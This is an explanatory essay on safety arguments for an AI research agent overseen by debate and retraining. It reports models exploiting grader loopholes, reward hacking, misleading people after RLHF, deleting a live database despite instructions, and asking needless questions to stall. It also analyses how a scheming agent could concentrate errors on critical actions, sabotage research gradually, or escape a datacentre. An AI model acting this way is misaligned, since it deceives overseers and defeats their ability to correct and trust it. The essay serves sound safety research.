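Some evidence suggests that models are more likely to exploit flaws in their grading when problems are hard. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using AI judges that wrongly accepted certain patterns of answer. The model exploited these loopholes only on hard problems. The training method rewards an attempt according to how much better it scores than the model's other attempts, so an accepted trick gains more when honest attempts mostly fail. Here it gained about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. If an agent's critical decisions are also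 its hardest, its errors could concentrate there without anyone intending it.

### Mistakes that judges share

A system learns something false when its judges consistently make the same mistake. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show that a few verdicts can be enough for this to happen. They trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with another model as judge. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

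One of the judges, set to be strict, tended to reject answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included twelve such capitals that the model Llama-3.1-8B could already name, and the judge rejected eleven of its twelve correct answers. Before training, Llama could also name 187 former-state capitals that were not in the training questions. Afterwards it refused to name 98% of them, though it still named nearly all present-day capitals. Training had not erased most of the answers, since Llama correctly named 94% of the refused capitals when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

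To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied the judge's verdicts at a more lenient setting and changed only those twelve by hand. Llama refused 5% of questions about unseen capitals when all twelve answers were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Yet its overall refusal rate stayed between 6% and 8%, so a developer watching that figure would have noticed little. Replacing the strict judge with a majority vote of five equally strict judges did not help, because they were uncertain about the same answers.

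Their results for individual mistakes are more reassuring. When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A judge's scattered errors may therefore do little damage beyond the questions where they occur, while errors about a recognisable kind of question spread. Llama's refusals were wasteful but harmless. The dangerous equivalent would be a judge that accepts one kind of answer too readily. The experiments give some cause for concern about this, because when a grader rewarded long answers, the habit of writing them spread to new questions in all eight runs.

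People also make many errors after hearing both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges improved from 41.3% accuracy before a debate to 57.6% afterwards, which still left them wrong on about 42% of questions. For training, it matters whether such errors are scattered or fall on the same kinds of question.

The structure of a debate can itself create shared errors. Buhl and colleagues describe a debater who defines a term differently in two subclaims. Since people judge only the simplest subclaims at the end, they may never see the two definitions together. Some debate protocols let the opponent expose the inconsistency by cross-examination, but prover-estimator debate does not.

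### Tolerating errors without finding them

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to protect a debate against human errors when nobody knows where they are. The method assumes that people are wrong on at most a share δ (ε in the paper) of the questions in some distribution. One debater defends a claim and the other attacks it. The attacker may overrule the human answers to any set of questions that makes up at most δ of the distribution. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win only with an argument that survives every such attack.

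The attacker's list of questions would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests using a frozen copy of the attacking model instead. Whenever the debate needs a human answer, the copy decides whether to overrule it. Testing the copy on random questions from the distribution checks that it doesn't overrule too many answers. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, and Irving is not sure how to avoid this.

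The choice of distribution raises the same problem. People might be right on 99% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer every argument towards the unusual 1% that people get wrong. Irving points out that developers can observe which questions trained debaters put to people. Developers would still have to assume that people are mostly right about those questions.

In a comment on Irving's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide what δ should be. Many of the questions have no known answers to check people's judgments against. Irving offered two approaches. For some questions, a larger team with more time and expertise can give better answers, which helps to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. Otherwise, developers could raise δ until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that the second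 approach "isn't amazing". It finds the largest allowance for error that leaves the system useful, but people may be wrong more often than that.

Dai also suspected that the defender would struggle to win on any hard question. Suppose that δ is 1% and the distribution covers a million questions. The attacker may then overrule 10,000 answers. If the defender's argument depends on only 300 answers, the attacker can overrule them all. Applying the 1% limit within each debate would prevent this, but would require assuming that people are mostly right in every debate, not just on average.

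### Mistakes that survive review

Even when reviewers catch most of an agent's mistakes, training changes which ones are left. Suppose an agent at first makes 20,000 mistakes a year, and reviewers miss 1,800 of them, or 9%. Training removes 18,000 of the mistakes that reviewers catch and none of those they miss. The agent now makes 2,000 mistakes a year, but reviewers miss 90% of them.

Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of selection in AI-written safety research, even from systems that are not scheming. They add that AI systems may make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested.

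It is less clear whether training for approval also makes models better at misleading people. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of. In the study, people had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long stories. After training, the model was no more accurate, but people accepted its wrong answers more often. In one version of the experiment, the share they accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

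However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the original set-up. The software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The automated judge that set the rewards was never given the stories, so it could only reward answers for sounding plausible. When they repeated one version with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training for approval can create an incentive to mislead. But the original results are weak evidence of how often ordinary training leads models to mislead people.

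Selection alone can still cause trouble, and a developer cannot detect it from the training data. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this for training in which an automatic checker sets the rewards. If the checker gave identical verdicts in two possible worlds, but some of the answers it accepted were correct in one and wrong in the other, training would go the same way in both. Records of every answer, reward and change to the model would therefore not reveal which world the developer was in. To find out, the developer needs a source of correct answers other than the checker.

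### Accident and strategy

None of the causes so far requires a system that intends harm. A scheming system, however, would choose where to err. It could fail on all 40 critical actions and use only 2% of the 2,000 errors that the bound allows.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail consistently. They gave models each task at least 30 times and divided the errors into bias, the tendency to fail in the same way each time, and variance, the inconsistency between attempts. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

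This is useful evidence about most errors, but weak evidence about the 40 critical actions. If 1,960 of the agent's errors were random and 40 were strategic, 98% of its errors would still look like accidents. Inconsistent errors can also be concentrated, as when an agent fails unpredictably on hard tasks and almost never on easy ones. And a consistent error need not be strategic. For example, Llama refused to name the capital of Yugoslavia in all six training runs, although it had no hidden objective.

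Whether an accident can cause a catastrophe depends on how much skill the catastrophe requires. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes conditions under which simple or random behaviour is provably safe, and only a system that pursues a wrong objective with extraordinary competence causes disaster. Secretly sabotaging a research programme may also require such competence. Other disasters need only one careless command. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

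Developers could look for strategic errors by varying how much a system gains from a mistake while keeping the task's difficulty the same. Strategic errors should become more common as the gain increases, while accidents should stay about as common. A system that recognised the test might behave well throughout, so finding no increase in errors would be weaker evidence than finding one.

### Whether the worst mistakes are the easiest to catch

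Buhl and colleagues suggest that people may be less likely to overlook more serious mistakes. If so, the mistakes that remained after training would be mostly unimportant, and the covariance between severity and error in the harm formula would be negative. They call this plausible, but their safety case does not rely on it.

The research agent's ordinary errors cause about 2,000 units of loss a year. For critical failures to add no more than that on average, the error rate on critical actions would have to be no higher than 0.005%, one-twentieth of the overall rate.

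Judges could make fewer errors on critical actions if they can tell which actions are critical and examine them more carefully. They are also more likely to catch a serious mistake when it is conspicuous, such as a command to delete a year's data. But a false measurement can look like thousands of harmless numbers. Its severity also depends partly on whether anyone notices it. The company may lose an afternoon's work if a reviewer catches the false figure, but it may release a dangerous model if nobody does.

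The hope is weaker still if the system is scheming. Even if judges catch nearly all serious mistakes, the system would look for the ones they miss, and a single reliable blind spot on a critical action could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Some experiments are encouraging. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) examined 505 runs in which AI agents had permission to raise their scores by illegitimate means. Reviewers cleared 6.5% of the runs, but the individual tricks that raised scores most escaped detection only 0.4% of the time. However, the pattern was uneven, and a trick that raises a score a lot does not necessarily do great harm.

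Rabanser and colleagues found that when agents broke rules in a simulated customer service job, most violations were of low or moderate severity. That could mean the agents avoided serious mistakes, or only that the job offered few chances to make them. Distinguishing the two would require the error rate among actions where a serious mistake was possible. Their severity scale also counts the worst violations as only four times as bad as the mildest, whereas in the research agent's case the ratio is a million to one.

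Buhl and colleagues also think that a proven low error rate should make developers more confident that the system has good intentions in general. It would be good evidence against bad habits that cause errors in many places, but much weaker evidence against scheming, because a scheming system would also be right in almost all cases.

The claim about severity needs different tests for accidental mistakes and deliberate sabotage. For accidental mistakes, experts could re-examine a sample of the agent's work with far more time than the judges had, grade each mistake by the harm it could have done, and check whether the judges had missed fewer of the serious ones. For sabotage, a second team could take each of the 40 critical actions and try to write a harmful version that the judges would approve. If the team succeeded on even a few, a scheming agent might too, even if the judges had caught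 almost every serious mistake in the first test.

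## Why retraining protects only against recoverable mistakes

If the research agent fails on a critical action, retraining can make the same failure less likely, but it cannot reverse the damage. How well retraining protects therefore depends on how much harm the agent can do before the developers correct it. Christiano made this precise in 2021 with a formal definition of low stakes. He also argued that in a low-stakes deployment, a good training objective and regular retraining are enough to keep the total harm small.

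### The formal definition of low stakes

Suppose an AI system makes T decisions in a row. For decision t, let U_t(y) be the expected value of everything that follows if the system chooses y and then behaves as an aligned system would for ever after. Two numbers describe the deployment:

- The stake bound h is the largest possible difference between U_t(y) and U_t(y′), for any decision and any two choices y and y′.
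- The latency k is the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. Developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k.

Regret is the total value lost compared with a system that was aligned throughout. Christiano aims to keep regret to at most a constant multiple of hk√T. The product hk is the most damage the system can do before retraining corrects it, and a deployment is low-stakes if hk is small relative to everything at stake.

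Because U_t covers everything that follows a decision, h includes the decision's lasting consequences. But h is very small for a mistake that an aligned system would soon repair. Suppose the agent writes down a false measurement in the second hour of its 12-hour run. An aligned agent would correct the figure before the paper left the datacentre, so h for the false entry is almost zero. The loss is counted at the last decision where the agent could have corrected the figure but did not. If the company then relies on the figure to release a dangerous model, h for that one decision is the full 1,000,000 units of a critical failure.

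In an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why he prefers to start by assuming low stakes rather than with the usual division between outer and inner alignment. The low-stakes assumption is about the setting where a system is used. A researcher who instead assumes that the system will adopt whatever objective it was trained on is assuming that part of the algorithm works, and may unknowingly leave most of the difficulty in that part.

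### Why retraining should keep regret small

Christiano's argument begins by dividing the total loss among the individual decisions. Suppose an aligned system would produce 100 units of value over three decisions. The actual system's first choice lowers this to 98, its second does no harm, and its third lowers it to 93. The losses of 2, 0 and 5 add up to the total regret of 7. The same sum works for any number of decisions, because each U_t assumes aligned behaviour afterwards and so the value left after one decision is the starting point for the next:

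regret = sum over t of [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)],

where y_t is the system's choice and y*_t is the aligned system's choice.

If the developers reward each choice according to U_t, this sum is exactly what training reduces, and theorems about online learning apply to it. The standard theorem covers convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. For these losses, gradient descent keeps the total within order h√T of the best fixed model's total. Christiano works through the case k = 1 and expects longer delays to behave similarly.

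Because √T grows more slowly than T, the bound on the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. With k = 10 and constants ignored, the bound on total loss is 1,000h after 10,000 decisions, or 0.1h per decision. After 1,000,000 decisions it is 10,000h, or 0.01h per decision.

The bound also covers losses that occur while the agent adapts to new kinds of research question, so the developers do not have to foresee every situation. Christiano therefore thinks a developer in a low-stakes setting can concentrate on finding a good objective.

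### What the argument assumes

The developers need to know the value of each decision. Nobody can compute U_t exactly, and some consequences take years to appear, so Christiano settles for a system that, judged in advance, is expected to do as well as an aligned one. He gave Filan the example of an AI assistant that writes emails. Its user could rate an email before it is sent, wait for the reply, or judge three years later whether the assistant's emails had helped build a friendship. Waiting gives better evidence but increases the latency. If the company waited a month to see whether the research agent's results held up, the agent would take about 167,000 more actions in that time. Debate is meant to produce reliable verdicts without the wait.

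The system must also be unable to interfere with its own retraining. If it could quickly corrupt the training process or take resources out of human control, the stakes would already be high.

The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex, so Christiano offers a heuristic argument for them. He argues that when gradient descent fails to find the best model, the failure should affect aligned and misaligned models about equally. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method would already have to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than a misaligned one. He knew of no experiments that clearly contradicted this argument, but said such experiments would change his mind. The heuristic compares the system with the best model that training can find, so it gives little assurance if training cannot find a safe one.

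Frequent retraining of a deployed system is already practical. Cursor described retraining its coding agent, Composer, on its work for real users and producing a new version every five hours. But k counts decisions, and the research agent takes about 167 an hour, so a five-hour cycle would make k about 830 for one copy and 8,300 for ten copies working at once. No system can lose more than hT in T decisions, so Christiano's bound is informative only if k is below √T. For the agent's 2,000,000 actions a year, √T is about 1,400. (With convex losses, developers could do better by running k learners in rotation. Each would make T/k decisions and lose about h√(T/k), for a total of h√(kT).)

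With fast retraining, models also learn a flawed objective quickly. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor's models learned to issue broken commands to their tools because these commands received no negative rewards.

### Imperfect judges

Christiano's bound assumes a perfect objective. In a footnote, and without a proof, Buhl and colleagues suggest a version for a system trained by imperfect oversight. Its regret is of the order of

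hk√T + hε′T,

where ε′ is the error rate that debate training is meant to guarantee.

The retraining term, hk√T, covers mistakes that the system makes before it has adapted. The oversight term, hε′T, covers mistakes that remain however long training continues. If judges consistently approve a certain kind of wrong answer, further training does not remove it. The average loss from these remaining mistakes can be as high as hε′ per decision, so the total grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

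The table uses k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, again ignoring constants.

| Decisions (T) | Retraining term | Oversight term | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000h | 100h | 0.11h |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000h | 10,000h | 0.02h |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000h | 1,000,000h | 0.011h |

The terms are equal when T = (k/ε′)², which is 1,000,000 here. Beyond that point, the quality of the judging matters more than the speed of retraining. At 100,000,000 decisions, retraining twice as often would cut the total by less than 5%, while halving ε′ would cut it by 45%. The average loss allowed per decision never falls below hε′, or 0.01h, however long the system runs.

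### When one decision can cost everything

Suppose a single decision could destroy everything at stake, which has total value V, so that h = V. With the same k and ε′, the bound after 1,000,000 decisions is 20,000V. The loss cannot exceed V, so this bound rules out no possible loss.

Better oversight and faster retraining do not make the bound useful. Even with perfect judges (ε′ = 0) and retraining after every decision (k = 1), the bound is 1,000V. For a single decision it is V, which was already obvious. With the original k and ε′, the bound rules out any loss only if each decision puts less than 1/20,000 of everything at risk.

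The average loss shrinks as the system runs for longer, even with h = V. But an average is a sensible measure only if later successes can make up for earlier losses, and they can't if the company has lost everything, because it then makes no later decisions.

Christiano does not expect the low-stakes condition to hold everywhere. He told Filan that deployed systems will almost certainly be able to fail so quickly that the harm from individual bad decisions is "much too large to bound with an average case guarantee". His example is a system that works well except that, once in every quadrillion decisions, it decides to start killing people. A single research agent taking 2,000,000 actions a year would fail this way about once in 500 million years, but a billion copies taking a million actions each would do so about once a year. Testing would almost certainly have missed the failure.

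### Learning when some mistakes are irreparable

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that learning theory in general has this limitation. Most algorithms with proven regret bounds try every kind of behaviour and keep what works, which is reasonable only if the learner can recover from whatever it tries. Some theorems build in this assumption by judging the learner and its rival on the same sequence of situations, so a bad choice never puts the learner in a worse situation. Others assume that the learner can always get back to where it was, or that someone resets it after each attempt. The research agent's datacentre is reset after every run, which restores the machines but does not reverse anything the company has done because of the agent's paper.

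Without an assumption of this kind, trial and error cannot give a guarantee. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot know in advance which is which. Some definitions of regret miss this problem because they compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. Under those definitions, an agent in Hell counts as a success, since every action there is equally bad.

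Plaut, Zhu and Russell change both the goal and the source of information. In their model, the payoff from each action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all T decisions without a catastrophe. The agent never sees these probabilities, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe occurred. But it can ask a mentor to show it what they would do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

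This regret has to vanish in total, not just on average. If each of the research agent's actions carried a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the average risk would look negligible, but the chance of getting through a year of 2,000,000 actions without a catastrophe would be about 14%. To keep the year's risk below 1%, the average risk per action would have to be below about five in a billion.

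### Too few questions

Plaut and colleagues want the agent to become self-sufficient, so that the share of decisions on which it asks for help falls towards zero. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that this is generally incompatible with safety. In the worst case, the regret of any such agent approaches 1 as T grows, so the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe while the mentor almost certainly avoids one. This holds even if the agent knows every situation in advance.

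The proof constructs a world in which a question about one situation gives no information about most of the others. For instance, each situation could be a random number between 0 and 1, with that range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which rises from zero at the edges to 0.005% in the middle. Which action is safe varies independently from section to section. The mentor never causes a catastrophe, but an agent that asks it 1,000 questions learns which action is safe in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000. Over 1,000,000 decisions, the agent guesses wrongly about 450,000 times, with an average risk of 0.0025% each time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

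### When asking for help is enough

Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. One is that advice carries over between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation and write it as

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where m(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there. In words, if the mentor's advice was for a slightly different situation, following it is only slightly more dangerous. The number L says how quickly the danger grows with distance.

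They also assume that the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn. It must belong to a set of policies that the agent knows, and the set must meet one of two conditions:

- It has finite Littlestone dimension. This means there is a fixed limit on the number of mistakes a good learner would make if it heard the right answer after every guess, whatever situations it faced.
- It has finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many situations the policies can label in every possible way. In addition, the situations must be spread out, so that no small region of possibilities is much more likely than its size would suggest.

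The agent then mostly follows the policies that have best matched the mentor's past answers. It occasionally asks for help at random, and it always asks when its situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. The random questions keep the number of wrong actions down, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm each wrong action can do. The mentor's help therefore reduces both the error rate and the stakes, which debate training alone cannot do.

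Theorem 5.2 shows that if it takes n numbers to describe a situation, regret is of the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T. Regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help both fall towards zero as T grows. Theorem 5.3 shows that the same bound holds when the payoffs are added instead of multiplied.

The 2025 paper extends this to worlds in which each action affects what the agent faces next, no one resets the agent, and there is no way back from some states. The agent now has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster. Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor in the same state, let them act separately, and compare their total rewards. An agent that enters Hell on its first step while the mentor enters Heaven loses T − 1 units of reward relative to the mentor. Under this definition, it is enough for the average regret to approach zero, because an early catastrophe alone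 would prevent that. With a 1% chance of Hell on the first step, the average regret would stay near 1% however long the agent ran.

Theorem 10 shows that both the regret and the number of questions can grow more slowly than T, under the same conditions on the mentor's policy. It also requires local generalisation to apply to the results of actions, so that copying the mentor's action from a similar state leads to similar results. The proof relies on an algorithm that avoids catastrophe for every admissible definition of catastrophe. Such an algorithm must stay close to the states the mentor would reach, so its rewards also stay close to the mentor's.

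The agent has to ask a great many questions, on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of actions and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, 2,000,000 actions would require about 53,000 questions if n is 1, about 1 million if n is 10, and almost 1.9 million if n is 100. Describing a research agent's situation, with its code, data and half-finished experiments, would surely take many more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting the agent with a stock of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably. They also concede that the algorithm needs to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing method can do, and that it is not ready for practical use.

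### What a mentor would be

These theorems guarantee only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether". Their examples are a doctor who supervises AI doctors and a driver who can take over a robotic vehicle, both of whom already know how to do the job.

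The mentor in the theorems has to name the right action, but scalable oversight is for work where people cannot do that. In his interview with Filan, Christiano distinguished three kinds of task. In the first, a person can show the system what to do. In the second, the person could not do the task but can tell which of two attempts is better. In the third, the person hopes the AI will help work out which attempt is better. The theorems apply most naturally to the first kind, which is the easiest.

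A developer could try to use debate as the mentor. The agent would pause before an unfamiliar action, two models would debate what to do, and a human judge would decide. But the agent would inherit any errors from the debates. If debate has an error rate of 0.1%, and the developer can't show that the errors occur outside critical actions, then they can't show that this mentor is almost always safe. The developer would again be relying on an average error bound, even though they turned to a mentor because such a bound was not enough.

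A mentor who is cautious but not brilliant is a more promising idea. People who cannot tell which experiment would be most informative may still know that it is safe to stop and report the problem. Both papers by Plaut and his colleagues allow the mentor to make less than the best choices, but they then guarantee only that the agent will be about as productive as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues cite an earlier result by Kosoy in which the agent can do better, eventually approaching the best possible performance, if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The result also requires a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the world.

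A cautious mentor can refuse to let the agent change the company's security settings. But the agent may also ask whether to record a measurement as 0.31 or 0.13. Refusing every such request would end the research, and the mentor might have to repeat the experiment to answer correctly.

In the theorems, the rule for when to ask is part of the algorithm, but a trained language model learns when to ask from its rewards. According to the daily.dev summary, Cursor's models learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. A scheming agent would have the opposite incentive, to act as though a critical situation were familiar. To get the theorems' protection, a developer would need a separate detector that the agent could not influence to identify unfamiliar situations.

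If no mentor is available, an agent may still be able to do nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that either follows an existing policy or abstains, which always earns zero. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the loss grows at a limited rate as the situation becomes less familiar. They prove that an agent that always acts in its first round, without checking how unfamiliar the situation is, can have infinite expected regret. If the agent acts only in a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops acting wherever the evidence shows it is harmful, its average regret approaches zero for any fixed distribution of situations.

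If every situation is far from familiar ones, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that average regret vanishes, because the agent cannot learn whether acting is worthwhile without risking disaster. The result also assumes that doing nothing is safe. This is plausible for an agent in a sealed datacentre, but not for a system already controlling something, such as a car at speed.

### Slow deterioration

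A deployment can meet the definition of low stakes and still end badly. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people did not understand what the systems were doing, because each step could make things slightly worse without anyone objecting.

In the bound for imperfect judges, this harm belongs to the oversight term. Suppose no single decision can lose more than 1/100,000 of everything at stake. With an error rate of 1%, the mistakes that judges approve could lose a tenth of everything over the first 1,000,000 decisions, and all of it by the ten-millionth. Retraining would not slow these losses, because the judges would reward each mistake.

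The research agent could cause harm of this kind without a single false statement. Each of its 1,000 papers a year might present the evidence so that one safety measure looked slightly less useful than it was. Together, the papers might change the company's policy even though no single paper would. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a debate about whether a paper contains untrue claims could miss statements that are true but misleading. They expect the debates about individual actions to help somewhat, but accept that handling harmless-looking errors that add up may require other methods.

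Christiano told Filan that he thinks gradual decline is more likely than a sudden revolt. He compared humanity to a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates are never quite carried out, and who can never discover whom to hold responsible. People might keep relying on AI systems even after becoming uneasy, because nothing else could do the work as efficiently. By the time people wanted to stop, the systems might also control whatever was needed to replace them. Developers could then no longer count on retraining the systems, so a deployment that began as low-stakes would have become high-stakes.

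## Counting how many wrong actions a disaster would take

Buhl and colleagues defend claim 4 by counting the wrong actions a disaster would take. If it would take at least Z, and the research agent makes fewer than Z in a run, then no single run can cause a disaster. The argument doesn't depend on which actions are wrong, so it can work even if errors fall in the worst possible places. But it needs a reliable figure for Z and a limit on the errors in each run, and an average error rate provides neither.

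### Three threats and one worked argument

The sketch treats every remaining error as chosen by an adversary, so the few errors in a run could be coordinated steps towards a single harmful result. The argument therefore starts with the kinds of harm the agent could cause.

An agent in an offline datacentre can reach the outside world only by sending something out or by getting out itself. Buhl and colleagues therefore list three threats:

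- research sabotage, in which the agent produces false papers;
- malicious code, which leaves the datacentre along with the papers;
- escape from the datacentre.

They would ask experts to confirm that the list is complete. They work out an argument only for research sabotage, and say that a similar argument or a different one could deal with malicious code and escape. Those two may well be harder to rule out by counting. A false paper has to pass review and then mislead the people who act on it, whereas a hidden program might need only one person to open a file, and an escape might need only one security flaw. The sketch assumes that the datacentre is secure enough.

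The first of two steps in the argument about sabotage is the claim that sabotage needs at least Z bad actions, such as faking data, setting up misleading experiments or putting bugs in the code. The finished paper would have to survive repeated debates, and the agent would have to prepare it using only actions that the debates about individual steps did not flag. Buhl and colleagues would support this claim with threat modelling, a systematic study of how an adversary could do harm, but they do not carry out the study or give a value for Z.

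The second step is that the agent cannot take Z bad actions in one run. Buhl and colleagues call this step straightforward. The developer would calculate the expected number of bad actions from the error rate and the number of actions, and compare it with Z.

### Ten wrong actions in one run

The 40 critical actions described earlier would make Z equal to 1, because any one of them could cause a disaster alone. Suppose the company changed its procedures so that a disaster now takes at least ten wrong actions in the same run. With 2,000 actions per run and an error rate of 0.1%, the agent makes two errors per run on average, well short of ten.

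Some runs will contain more than two, however. If errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely, the number of errors N in a run closely follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. The chance of ten or more is

P(N ≥ 10) = 1 − (sum over j from 0 to 9 of e^(−2) × 2^j / j!) ≈ 0.005%.

Over 1,000 runs, the chance that at least one contains ten errors is about 4.5%.

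If the developer knows only the average, the limit is much weaker. Markov's inequality gives

P(N ≥ Z) ≤ (average errors per run) / Z = 2/10 = 20%.

So 200 of the year's 1,000 runs could contain ten errors each and the other 800 none. All 2,000 errors could even fall in a single run, making every action in it wrong. The table shows how the two calculations change with Z.

| Z | Independent errors: chance per run | Independent errors: chance in 1,000 runs | Average only: runs a year that could contain Z errors |
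|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | almost 100% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 5.3% | almost 100% | 400 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4.5% | 200 |
| 15 | 0.0000004% | 0.0004% | 133 |

With independent errors, raising Z from 10 to 15 cuts the yearly risk more than 10,000-fold. If only the average is known, the same change cuts the maximum number of disasters by a third. To rule out even one run with ten errors, the developer would need fewer than ten errors in the whole year, or an error rate below 0.0005%.

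The sketch's conclusion therefore depends mostly on errors being independent, which conflicts with its assumption that each error does as much harm as it can. A competent adversary would choose when to make its errors, and could put ten in one run while using only 0.5% of the 2,000 that the bound allows in a year. A developer who makes the worst-case assumption about harm has no good reason to assume that errors are independent.

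Whether errors are independent also depends on how the company counts actions. Suppose it divided every action into ten smaller ones, so that a run contained 20 errors on average and a disaster took 100. If those errors were independent, the chance of a disaster would be practically zero, even though the agent hadn't changed. But errors can't be independent on both scales, because if whole actions fail independently, the small actions inside them fail in groups.

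Uncertainty about the error rate has a similar effect. Buhl and colleagues suggest using a probability distribution for ε instead of a single value. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that the rate is 0.05%, but sees a 5% chance that it is 1%. The average is still about 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that runs average ten errors each.

The developer would not need to assume that errors are independent if they could show that every run has an error rate below 0.5%. No run could then contain ten errors, even though 0.5% is five times the average rate. But the debate theorems do not give such a limit. Training on whole runs and counting a run with ten wrong actions as a single mistake would not be enough either, because an error rate of 0.1% among runs would still allow one such run a year.

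### How errors cluster

Current AI agents are much more likely to make an error right after another error, so their errors are far from independent. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

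Suppose the research agent still averaged two errors per run, but each error was followed by another as often as in these data. About 0.8% of runs would then contain ten or more errors using the software engineering figure, and about 2.5% using the computer use figure. That is 8 to 25 runs a year, compared with about one every 20 years if errors were independent.

Some of this clustering probably comes from difficult tasks, on which an agent would make many mistakes even if none of them caused another. The reason for the clustering does not affect the count. More importantly, many later errors are consequences of the first. Ten errors that all follow from one misread file may do no more harm than the misreading alone, so a cluster of accidents is much less dangerous than ten errors that a schemer chose. This difference cannot lower the sketch's estimate, because the sketch assumes that every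 error is chosen.

An early mistake has a long time to spread. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model trace the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, which would be around action 360 of the research agent's 2,000. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction.

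One cause of clustering may be fixable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors when they could see their own earlier errors, and stayed accurate for longer when they saw only their most recent steps. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when models reason before they answer. Fixing this cause would not help with a false belief the agent has saved in a file, or with a task that is too hard.

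### Estimating Z

To estimate Z, a developer could work backwards from each unacceptable outcome and list every path the agent could take to cause it. Z is the number of wrong actions on the shortest path. Suppose the outcome is that the company releases a dangerous model because of a false measurement. If the agent types the measurement into the paper and nobody checks it, the path has one step. If separate software records each experiment, the agent must also make the record match. If the company requires three different experiments to give the same answer, the agent must falsify all three.

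The developer should first look for paths to disaster that take only one wrong action, since a single such path defeats the argument. A testing team could take the record of a normal run, change one action in any way, and see whether the result passed every check and could do unacceptable harm. A run has 2,000 actions to change, but about 2 million pairs of actions and almost 3 × 10^26 sets of ten, so for paths longer than one or two actions the team has to rely on its imagination.

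Such a search can only give an upper bound on Z. If the team finds a path with four steps, then Z is at most 4. If it finds none, Z may still be 4, because the agent may think of something the team did not. Estimates of Z will therefore tend to be too high, which is dangerous because it makes a disaster seem harder to cause than it is.

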